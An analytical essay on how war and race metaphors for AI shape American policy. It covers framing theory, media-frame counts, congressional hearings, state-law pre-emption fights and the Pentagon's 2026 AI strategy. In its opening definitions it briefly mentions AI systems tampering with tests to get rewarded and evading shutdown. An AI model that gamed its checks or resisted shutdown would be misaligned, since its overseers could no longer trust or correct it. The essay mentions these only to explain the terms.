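# How the war metaphor shapes policy responses to advanced AI risk

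## What is a framing, and how could it shape policy?

Politicians, company executives, journalists and researchers often describe artificial intelligence (AI) in terms of war. They speak of an arms race with China, machines that could turn on their makers, and a national mobilisation to keep the technology safe. Others compare AI to an alien arrival, pollution or an industrial disaster. Each comparison implies a view of who is at fault and what governments should do, so the choice of words may affect laws and budgets.

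Most of this debate concerns advanced AI, a loose term for the most capable general-purpose systems and the stronger ones that developers expect to build. Such systems write software, carry out research tasks and increasingly act for their users with little supervision. A system is misaligned when it pursues aims or uses means that its developers or users did not want. It need not be hostile. For example, a programming system rewarded for passing tests may learn to tamper with the tests. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably correct or stop the systems they have built. It could happen abruptly, if a system evades shutdown, or over many years, as people hand over more work and decisions than they can practically take back.

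### How a metaphor carries conclusions

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, so that conclusions about the second carry over to the first. In *Metaphors We Live By*, Lakoff and Johnson (1980) argued that people do this in thought and action as well as in speech, mostly without noticing. One of their examples is the American energy crisis of the 1970s, which President Jimmy Carter called "the moral equivalent of war".

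The phrase led people to make a series of small inferences about the energy crisis. Wars have enemies, so the crisis was given a foreign enemy, whom cartoonists drew in Arab headdress. Wars threaten a nation's survival, so energy had to come before other priorities. Wars require sacrifice, so the public would have to give things up. People could make each inference from what they already knew about war, without any argument about energy.

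With this wording, Carter also took for granted what energy was and left open only how to get enough of it. At the time, the energy analyst Amory Lovins was proposing a different metaphor, a choice between two paths. The "hard" path relied on oil, coal and nuclear power, and needed large amounts of capital and military protection. The "soft" path relied on sun, wind and other renewable sources, and needed neither. In Lovins's description, the problem was the energy system itself, and a foreign enemy was irrelevant. Lakoff and Johnson remark that Carter was the more powerful of the two, and that powerful people get to impose their metaphors.

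Their evidence is almost entirely linguistic. It shows which conclusions Carter's phrase made easy to draw, but not how many Americans drew them or whether Congress would have voted differently if he had used a path metaphor instead.

### What a frame contains

A frame is a way of describing an issue that selects some aspects and leaves others out, and a metaphor is one way to build a frame. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) drew together scattered uses of the term in the social sciences and listed four things a speaker can do with a frame: define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. A text may do only some of these.

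Entman's example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters treated certain civil wars abroad as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them for atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side. Someone who describes AI as a war with a rival state can supply the same four elements in one sentence. The problem is the rival's progress, the cause is its ambition, the judgement is that it is an aggressor, and the remedy is to build faster.

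What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American political elites debated whether to attack Iraq at once or try sanctions first and probably attack later. Almost nobody prominent argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists therefore did not treat negotiation as news, the idea gained few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. Entman calls this power of framing self-reinforcing. An argument about how to win an AI race could narrow in the same way, with everyone debating tactics and nobody prominent asking whether to race at all. Standard terms make this worse, because a speaker who avoids them risks sounding ill-informed.

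As evidence that frames influence people, Entman relied on an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Of those told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it. Of those told that 400 would die under it, which is the same outcome, 22 per cent did. The effect was large, but the subjects were judging an imaginary disease, with no opposing party or newspaper to offer them the other wording. Entman also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own beliefs.

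### When an issue becomes a matter of survival

War language may also affect the procedures governments use to make decisions. In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver treated the word "security" as a speech act, meaning an utterance that does something, as a promise does. An official who calls a development a security problem claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it. Wæver and fellow international relations scholars Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed the idea in their book *Security* (1998), which presents security as a type of politics that can extend to almost any issue.

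Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures seem justified and ordinary debate is cut short. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) outlines the theory. An actor, usually someone with authority, declares that something with a claim to survive (a state, an economy, a species) faces an existential threat. An audience must accept this claim before emergency measures become legitimate. Until then, the actor has made only a "securitizing move". A minister who tells parliament that AI threatens the nation's existence is making such a move. If parliament responds with an ordinary bill, committee hearings and amendments, the issue has stayed within normal politics.

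The theory is designed to explain why governments respond differently to different threats, but it doesn't help us decide whether a threat is real. For example, traffic kills many more people each year than terrorism does, yet governments have treated only terrorism as grounds for suspending civil rights. Some critics reply that certain problems deserve emergency treatment, usually citing climate change. People who think advanced AI could kill everyone can make the same reply, which is reasonable if they are right about the danger.

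Wæver's more practical doubts were about applying security thinking to the environment. Security thinking developed around conflicts in which one side tries to force another to submit, but environmental damage is mostly unintentional. Treating it as an attack invites centralised state responses that often suit it badly, and encourages people to blame other countries for damage they are contributing to themselves. Buzan preferred to make producers and consumers include environmental costs in their ordinary accounts. Much of what people fear from AI also involves no attacker, including misalignment such as test tampering, and slow dependence on machines.

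### Fifty-five comparisons for AI

War is one of many analogies for AI. The fullest catalogue is the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas. It sorts 55 analogies from expert, political and public debate into five groups.

| Group | What the comparison describes | One example | What it brings to policymakers' attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essence | What AI is | Alien | Incomprehensibility, deception |
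| Operation | How AI works | Optimisation process | Systems that pursue the wrong target or game the measure |
| Relation | How people stand towards AI | Frontier | Danger and opportunity in a space with little oversight |
| Function | What people use AI for | Critical strategic asset, like nuclear weapons | Geopolitics, development races between states, proliferation |
| Impact | Unintended effects of AI | Societal pollutant | Erosion of reliable information online |

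Neither "war" nor "race" has its own entry. The entries mostly compare the technology itself to something, whereas a race or a war is a relation between parties. Someone can therefore believe both that AI is merely a tool and that two countries are racing for it.

Maas also distinguishes five stages at which analogies can act on policy. The first is innovation. Soviet ideologists in the 1950s condemned cybernetics as a bourgeois pseudoscience, and Soviet researchers came to treat computers as aids to human thought, while American programmes tried to build machines that could think. The second is the study of a technology's effects, since a label influences which disciplines study the subject and what methods they use. The third is the regulatory agenda. An analyst's definition of "AI" determines which figures count in comparing countries, and so which country appears to be ahead, which matters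 for any talk of a race.

The fourth stage is policymaking. If officials describe AI systems as products, product-safety law seems the natural way to regulate them, but it may miss risks that arise during development, before the systems go on sale. The last stage is legislation and the courts. American law shields online services from liability for content their users post. A judge who likens a chatbot to a search engine might extend some of that protection to its maker, while a judge who thinks the chatbot creates content might hold the maker liable for it.

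One of Maas's cases is the US armed forces' description of the internet, for over a decade, as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space. According to Maas, this language expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The case is suggestive, but the armed forces also had institutional reasons to want the work, and foreign hackers were attacking American networks regardless of the language used. In historical cases like this, it is rarely possible to separate the effect of a word from the interests of the people who use it. Maas is also cautious, noting that in a well-known experiment on crime, changing the metaphor shifted people's preferences but did not overturn the majority view.

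### Three meanings of "war"

Researchers have noticed war talk about AI in several places. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI*, a survey of studies mostly from 2025, lists war and race among the recurring metaphors for AI development in the media, and war among those that researchers found in work on the European Union's AI Act. The survey found no academic study devoted to the metaphors of AI safety. Precision would help here, because speakers use "war" for three different things.

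The war metaphor takes three forms. The first is war between states over AI, in which the enemy is another country and AI is the weapon or the prize. The second is war between humans and AI, in which the machines are the enemy. The third is wartime mobilisation against AI risk, in which the enemy is the danger itself and the model is a government that redirects money, factories and scientists to a common purpose.

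These meanings support different and sometimes opposite policies. If China is the enemy, an American government has reason to hurry and to keep secrets. But if the enemy is the risk itself, the government may need China as an ally, and hurrying may add to the risk. A speaker who shifts between meanings can use the urgency of the third to serve the aims of the first, for instance by citing the danger of uncontrollable AI as a reason to build it before a rival does.

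Some of this language is literal. Armed forces use AI to analyse images, guide drones and help select targets, and they watch what their rivals are building. Militaries have also long funded AI research. Maas recounts that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a billion-dollar programme from 1983 to 1993 that aimed to build thinking machines. When states build up AI weapons in response to each other, "arms race" is a literal description, and the security dilemma, the worry that one side's defensive steps will alarm the other, applies directly. The phrase is metaphorical when it describes two companies competing for customers, or countries compared by how many research papers they publish. Many cases fall in between, because hospitals and armies can use the same chips and models.

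Wæver gives a reason not to define war by weapons alone. Following the Prussian strategist Clausewitz, he held that a contest is a war if it moves from challenge to resistance to escalation and finally to victory or defeat, whether or not the means are military. By that standard, two governments struggling over chip supplies can follow the logic of war without firing a shot, because each is trying to bend the other's will. A misaligned AI system fits only if it has something like a will, and many of the failures that worry researchers do not depend on one. Even when the word "war" is accurate, it is still a frame. Saying truthfully that two armies compete in AI draws attention to the armies and away from everything else the technology is doing.

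### Four questions for any framing

Entman's four functions cover what a description contains, but not how anyone would know that the remedy had worked. This gap matters for war language, which implies that there will be a victory. Four plain questions address both points, and Carter's energy war serves as an example.

What is the danger? For Carter it was a hostile foreign supplier, and for Lovins it was a way of producing energy.

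A framing can suggest who must act. A war needs a commander and an obedient public, while Lovins's soft path gave more room to small and local producers. Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* notes that describing AI as a personal assistant or a toolbox leaves its ethics to the individual user, while describing it as a social system implies that institutions should respond.

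A framing affects what counts as success. Lakoff and Johnson imagine Carter announcing that he had won a major energy battle. If sanctions had forced oil exporters to halve their prices, anyone who accepted the war metaphor would have agreed. On Lovins's view, the same result might have counted as a setback, since cheap oil encourages people to burn more of it. Similarly, when AI development is framed as a race between states, success means finishing first, whether or not the winner can control what it has built.

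Wars between states usually end with a surrender or a treaty. A country needs energy every year, so a war for energy has no such end, and the emergency powers that a government takes for the duration of the war have no obvious expiry date.

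## How did AI come to be described as a race and a war?

The US Congress held its first hearing devoted to AI in November 2016. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, chaired it, and his office published his opening statement in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the statement was about business and daily life. Cruz compared AI to the moving assembly line and the internet, and talked about earlier diagnoses, self-driving cars and a forecast that AI could double growth rates. He turned to other countries only near the end, saying that the United States led the field but that "ceding leadership" to China, Russia and other governments would put the country at a technological disadvantage and could affect national security.

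Cruz thought the United States had a lead it could lose, but he never used the word "race" or named an enemy. The Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016) noted that the senators seemed particularly interested in removing barriers to innovation.

Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, which was then a non-profit, testified at the same hearing. In his written testimony, *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he warned that the United States had "a lead, but hardly a monopoly", since Chinese teams had won the top categories of an image recognition contest that year. He advised competing on applications and cooperating on basic research. He argued that open publication attracted the best scientists, and that foreign firms such as China's Baidu had opened laboratories in the United States and begun publishing too. He also wanted the government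 to hold more contests in the literal sense, such as DARPA's 2004 contest for self-driving cars on a 150-mile desert course.

OpenAI's leaders soon had a different message for other audiences. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history published in 2026, repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, now the company's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) He said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that Altman was making a sales pitch.

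### China's plan and the American reply

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Cruz's statement shows that Americans already feared losing an AI race, though Transformer dates that fear to 2017. The plan gave American politicians and companies a rival's target and deadline to quote. Soon after, in a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race.

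The comparison spread quickly. In February 2018 a House subcommittee held *Game Changers* (2018), the first of three hearings on AI. The trade publication MeriTalk covered it under the heading "The New Space Race?" and reported that the chairman, Will Hurd, saw AI as a battle to be won. Much of the discussion was about research funding and a shortage of skilled workers. At a Senate hearing the same year on the misuse of Facebook users' data, the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

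James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, traces the phrase "arms race" to the naval rivalry between Britain and other European powers in the late nineteenth century. It returned with German rearmament in the 1930s and again with nuclear missiles in the 1950s and 1960s, when some critics used it to condemn competition they saw as mindless and wasteful. Lewis argues that politicians who announce an arms race usually want to increase spending, attack whoever is in office, or promote measures to reduce the risk.

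The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the idea official standing in 2021. The commission said in its report that the United States must win the AI competition and that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI. The commission treated foreign competition as a main reason to act, while Cruz had mentioned it as one consideration among several.

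### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the oversight of AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from the hearings and reports three themes that industry witnesses often raised and senators took up. The first two are that AI will bring enormous benefits and that its development is inevitable. She calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building AI that carries the country's values and interests.

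Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, urged senators not to copy China's "state-driven" regulation and contrasted it with Europe's rights-based approach and America's market-based one. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia wanted them to weigh national security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce its Communist Party's values, and asked how to promote AI that strengthens open societies. Coons and the other two senators Leach quotes on this theme are Democrats, so the language was not confined to Republicans.

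Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, instead compared AI development to a gold rush in the Wild West, with everybody trying to reach the gold and few law enforcers around. People compete in a gold rush, but they have no foreign enemy, and the obvious remedy is law enforcement. Blumenthal still used the comparison to explain why he thought a pause in AI development would not happen.

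Leach chose her quotations to illustrate themes and gives no frequencies, so we cannot tell from them how much of the 15 hours sounded like this. She also counts the witnesses inconsistently. There are 21 in her methods section and appendix, but in her findings she writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen". Of the 21 people in the appendix, eight are labelled "tech industry" alone, three more combine a current industry role with academic or research work, and two are former industry employees. Industry had a majority only if the mixed cases count, which is weaker than her claim that participants "overwhelmingly" represented it. She also places Dally's remark about the US lead in the first hearing, though her list has him testifying at the third.

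### "Sputnik moment" and "AI War"

On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which performed competitively with American systems while using a small fraction of the computing power that observers assumed those systems needed. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, told the Senate that people were calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" for AI, after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) recounts the speech and notes that people in Washington and Silicon Valley have responded to each major Chinese model since then by asking who is winning.

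On 21 January, one day after R1's release and before the market fell, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Wang was chief executive of Scale AI, which had a Pentagon contract worth $249 million. A code at the bottom of the advertisement led to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang had earlier told a House Armed Services subcommittee, while discussing actual combat, that the country quickest to integrate new technology into "war-fighting" would win. In the advertisement, he used "war" to mean the whole contest with China.

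Other politicians also began describing higher stakes that year, although most kept to the language of racing. In May Cruz, who in 2016 had spoken of a disadvantage, called the consequences of losing the AI race to China "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, quotes Cruz arguing that America should "outrace" China in innovation and avoid European-style regulation, and Schumer, who rarely agrees with him, warning that a country behind on AI would "fall behind everywhere". In June John Moolenaar, chairman of the House select committee on China, opened a hearing by calling AI "the space race of the 21st century". In July Trump spoke at an event titled "Winning the AI Race", held the week his administration published its AI Action Plan. In remarks quoted in Axios' *AI's global race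 in the dark* (2025), he said "America is the country that started the AI race" and promised that it would win.

Some of this escalation reflected real changes. AI had become far more capable since 2016, and when Cruz asked Altman in May 2025 whether the United States was still ahead, Altman said it was, but that China was not far behind. A senator could reasonably sound more alarmed than in 2016. But the vocabulary predated R1. Researchers who studied AI news in 2020 were already listing "Sputnik moment" among its stock phrases.

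Chinese state media also described a contest between nations. The news agency Xinhua celebrated R1 as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front. Liu and Widder compared US government texts, Xinhua's website, and posts on the American site Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu in the months after the release. The groups differed, for example, in how they discussed the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek had used, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export limits. American officials treated the chips as a chokepoint that had failed to hold, while Xinhua treated them as proof that a blockade had failed. People on Reddit mostly discussed Nvidia's share price. Engineers on Zhihu cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. The officials focused much more on the contest between nations than the enthusiasts on the discussion sites did.

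### Trump at the United Nations

In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly, "Whoever wins SI, whoever wins Superintelligence wins" (Innocent, 2026, *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*). "SI" was his new name for AI, which he said all US government documents would now call "super intelligence". He said the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. He also rejected any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he likened people who warn that AI will kill everyone to those who had warned about global warming.

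Journalists added to the metaphor. In the passage that Innocent quotes, Trump says "wins" five times but never says "race". The references to a race and to world domination come from the headline. Datoc (2026), in *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, summed up the speech as a declaration that the country would keep "racing" towards undisputed leadership. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) is an agency report of the same speech, and the newspaper listed "US-China AI War" among its keywords. The journalists did not invent the idea, since Trump had used the word "race" himself the year before. But many people know a speech only from its headline, and these headlines made this one sound more warlike than the words Trump used.

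Other speakers described a different danger. Earlier that day António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had said that people were handing over power to machines and that AI agents were "going rogue". Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that Guterres asked the leading countries to share information on safety risks. Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, were due to brief the Security Council the next day. Transformer lists both men among those who spread the idea of a race with China. But on 12 September Amodei had published an essay asking AI companies to slow down, and Altman had publicly supported it.

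### How common is the language?

*Mainframes* (2020), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, tried to measure how widespread the race metaphor was. It drew on more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in the news agency Reuters, the US site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. The search was for a "competition" frame, defined as any description of AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether states or companies. "Arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent" all counted.

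The number of such articles grew over the period, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015. That was a year before Cruz's hearing and two years before China's plan, so neither event can have started the habit, at least in these three outlets. CSET attributed the later decline to reporting on AI becoming more varied.

CSET then repeated the exercise on a much larger scale in *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), which searched 7.9 million LexisNexis articles from 325 US news sources, covering 2012 to 2020. It found 125,567 that mentioned AI and compared the competition frame with three others: killer robots, a world without work and an economic gold rush.

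| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year the share peaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

Competition was easily the most common of the four frames. Its share fell from a 2015 peak and then levelled off. Imbrie and colleagues suggest that foreign policy specialists may have adopted the frame first and passed it on to general news outlets, but the timing alone cannot confirm this. More than 95 per cent of the articles on AI used none of the four frames, and many of these were plain financial reporting.

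The competition figure also covers much more than rivalry between states. The search picked up articles in which "AI" appeared within 20 characters of words such as "battle", "rivalry" or "competition", so it included articles about companies competing for customers. AI companies made up 36 per cent of the organisations mentioned in these articles, and foreign governments 1.4 per cent. The largest single source was PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounted for about 30 per cent of all uses of the competition frame. The New York Times used the killer robots frame more often than the competition one.

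Imbrie and colleagues checked a sample of 250 articles and found six that arguably used a frame the search had missed. If the same rate held across the whole collection, the search overlooked about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as the 3,207 it found, though they treat the error as small. Errors of this size probably don't change the ranking of the four frames, but the percentages are approximate.

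These counts end two years before ChatGPT. Later research by Leach and by Liu and Widder found race language in Senate testimony and in official texts on both sides of the Pacific, but it did not extend the counts, so the frame's share of AI news may have risen or fallen since. AI coverage as a whole has grown. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, tracked articles mainly about AI in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, and found a sharp surge in 2023. Even if the frame's share had stayed the same, readers would now see far more talk of a race.

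Vicsek and colleagues also found that leading newspapers can be quite restrained. Three trained coders recorded 40 features, including benefits, costs and grand promises, in each of 208 articles published in the three newspapers between July 2021 and June 2022. Benefits dominated in 46 per cent of the articles and costs in 37 per cent. Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment at AI's failure to meet expectations, and disappointment was more common than hype. Nine in ten articles were mainly about the present. About a tenth mentioned AI's contribution to crime, war or security problems, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

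This is useful but limited evidence that the press does not simply repeat what the industry tells it. The coders measured optimism and did not look for talk of a race. A newspaper can be sceptical of a product and still assume that two countries are racing to build it. The articles also come from a quiet year before ChatGPT.

Benefits dominated in 71 per cent of articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, compared with 12 per cent of articles that quoted no such people.

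### Who uses it, and for what?

In *Mainframes*, CSET also sorted each use of the competition frame by whether it was meant to motivate a change, explain the state of the world, or criticise the frame itself. Explanation was the most common purpose throughout, but the share of articles using the frame for motivation or criticism was growing. Motivation and criticism were both more common in Defense One, which publishes opinion and analysis, than in Reuters.

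The Americans who most often used the frame to motivate action came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Outside the United States, its most frequent users came from the French and Russian governments. China may be missing from the top of that list only because the search covered English-language outlets. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, also names the industry and the US defence establishment as the loudest proponents of an AI arms race.

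The people in this history all wanted something from their audience. Zuckerberg and Wang ran technology companies, Cruz and Schumer sat in the Senate, and in 2019 the defence secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he asked technology firms to work with the military. Wanting something does not make them insincere, and Transformer, though critical, accepts that some advocates of the race story are true believers with legitimate concerns.

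People who want stricter control of AI use warlike language of their own. In *International AI Narratives Research*, Stone (2024) studied about 300,000 words from the EU, the UK and the US, many of them from committee meetings. The words came from political leaders, legislators, civil servants, companies, academics, campaigners and members of the public commenting on social media. Stone classified their metaphors using 22 "narrative frames".

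Industry speakers consistently used the language of a race. Civil servants spoke of a journey, with steps and milestones but often no stated destination. Campaigners and academics mixed many metaphors, prominently including war, which legislators and the public also used in all three places. Stone defines war broadly, including phrases such as "fallen victim to an algorithm", "combat misinformation" and "ticking time bomb". Some of these are so familiar that a speaker may not have been thinking of war, and very few involve a rival state.

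Stone argues that when people describe something as a race, they assume that everyone wants the prize and that the race has already begun. They can leave the opponents vague. They treat rules as a way to make sure the winner wins fairly, so they don't need to ask whether to run at all, and they expect the public to cheer. One of his examples is Amodei's 2023 testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Amodei asked for regulation, but he described it as part of the race, with testing at "regular checkpoints" as companies "race to be the first".

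A war needs an enemy, and Stone argues that campaigners go wrong by raising the alarm without agreeing on one. Some blame technology executives, whom most people distrust but don't consider evil. Others blame AI itself, which people find hard to see as an enemy once they have used it. Listeners who accept that there is a war then look for a plausible opponent and settle on a foreign state, which makes the industry's offer of a national champion sound sensible. Stone adds, from research on climate campaigns, that when campaigners never describe what victory would look like, support fades within 12 to 16 months and can end up lower than it began.

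If Stone is right, people who use war language to demand control of AI may be building support for the race. The argument is plausible, but a collection of speeches can show only what people say, and Stone did not track whether listeners' opinions changed. His talk also includes no table of how often each group used each frame. He takes the consistency of industry speakers as a sign of deliberate strategy, but it could also arise because company witnesses usually bring prepared testimony to hearings.

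Critics of race language have the smaller problem of having to repeat it. Lewis calls "AI arms race" a product of intellectual laziness but uses the phrase repeatedly in making that argument. Liu and Widder put it in their title. CSET's totals include articles that attacked the frame as well as those that embraced it.

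## Which policies has the race been used to justify?

American politicians and companies have cited the race with China when asking for weaker AI rules, faster building permits, bigger military budgets, and both tighter and looser limits on chip sales. When they cite it against a regulation, they usually argue that the rule would slow American companies and that falling behind China would be intolerable, so the rule must be dropped.

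Someone who argues this way has not yet weighed the rule's benefits against its drawbacks. That requires estimating how much harm the rule prevents, how long a delay it causes, how likely that delay is to change which country leads, and how much damage the change would do. If defeat is intolerable, the damage is effectively unlimited and the other estimates stop mattering. A rule that delays a company by two weeks is then rejected along with one that delays it by two years, regardless of how much harm either would have prevented.

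In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, law professor Abiri (2025) calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that national security comes first, but argues that the reasoning holds only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules cause enough delay to matter, and being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Many politicians say they want rules, provided the rules don't slow AI development. Altman asked senators in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". At a hearing of the House select committee on China, the Republican Dusty Johnson came closer to weighing safety against speed, according to Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race*. He called them "conflicting values" and asked how far pursuing one would harm the other. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence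 think tank, replied that he worried more that the country would not go fast enough. In Fox Business' account, neither man said how large either risk was.

### California's safety bill and the other states

In 2024 California legislators debated SB 1047, the first American bill that would have required AI companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing the bill, where campaigners warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He said it singled out the largest and most expensive models without regard to how risky their uses were, so the veto is weak evidence that the warning about China worked.

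Companies then made the argument to the federal government. When the White House asked for advice on AI policy in early 2025, OpenAI wrote that state laws could weaken the country's competitiveness and national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state laws on frontier models, the most capable ones. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race, and its chief executive said that a "patchwork" of state laws would give China a chance to pull ahead.

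In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI arms race. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the coming argument as one about federal minimum standards that states could add to, instead of a limit on what states can require.

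People who want Congress to pass a lax national AI law rather than a strict one use the race to justify it. They need a reason beyond companies' fair complaint about having to follow fifty different state laws, because a strict law would resolve that complaint just as well.

### The AI Action Plan, permits and power plants

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The administration proposed to remove regulatory barriers, discourage state AI laws, speed up data centre construction and buy more AI for the government, especially for the armed forces. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* quotes the plan's demand that private companies be "unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape" and its claim that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic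 and military benefits.

Members of Congress have since used the race to argue for various other policies. At a 2025 hearing on permits for broadband networks, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, compared how quickly America and China build high-speed railways, though he added that he did not want simply to copy China. In January 2026 he spoke of an "AI arms race" while his committee considered letting the president waive some environmental requirements for refineries of critical minerals, which are used in chips. Andy Barr, a Republican from Kentucky, said that China's new coal-fired power stations had put America "on the precipice of losing the AI race", and called for more coal.

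Electricity is a real constraint. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. Chinese grids also keep 80 to 100 per cent spare capacity, against about 15 per cent in American regional grids. But Chhabra took the 400-gigawatt figure from a report on China's record additions of wind and solar power, so it is a good reason to build faster but not to choose coal.

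Joe Khawam, a lawyer who formerly worked at the State Department, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that politicians use it "to unlock" policies that should be judged on their own merits. A waiver for a refinery, for example, may or may not be worth the pollution. Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, complained about his colleagues, saying "we just keep saying it and what strategies do we have?"

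### The Pentagon's wartime footing

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. Its head, Pete Hegseth, wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". He ordered officials to make the newest commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release, and to rank AI projects by speed and impact. He also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

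"Arms race" is closer to its literal meaning here than anywhere else in the debate, because the subject is armies. But Hegseth used war as a metaphor when he told officials in his own department to treat trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". The obstacles he wanted them to eliminate included slow data sharing, hiring rules, and the testing and certification of new systems. Some of these are surely just bureaucracy, but testing is also how an army finds out whether a system works.

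Hegseth did acknowledge a risk in moving fast, but wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which might mean the behaviour of AI models or agreement among Pentagon offices, and he gave no estimate of either risk. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Hegseth gave orders as if the race were a fact, without ever arguing that there was one.

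One of Hegseth's orders required every new AI contract to allow "any lawful use" of the model. Anthropic, which had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Singh recounts, Hegseth ordered the company labelled a supply-chain risk, using a power meant for foreign suppliers such as Huawei, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) nevertheless went on working with Anthropic. Excluding one of the country's leading AI companies works against the goal of giving soldiers the latest models.

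### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company limited its release. Officials spent weeks drafting an executive order in response. Most of the draft concerned the government's own computer defences, but one section invited AI companies to show their most capable models to security agencies before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

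On 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It cancelled the event about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on planes. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order. He said that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead". He also said the order "could have been a blocker" (Washington Times, 2026).

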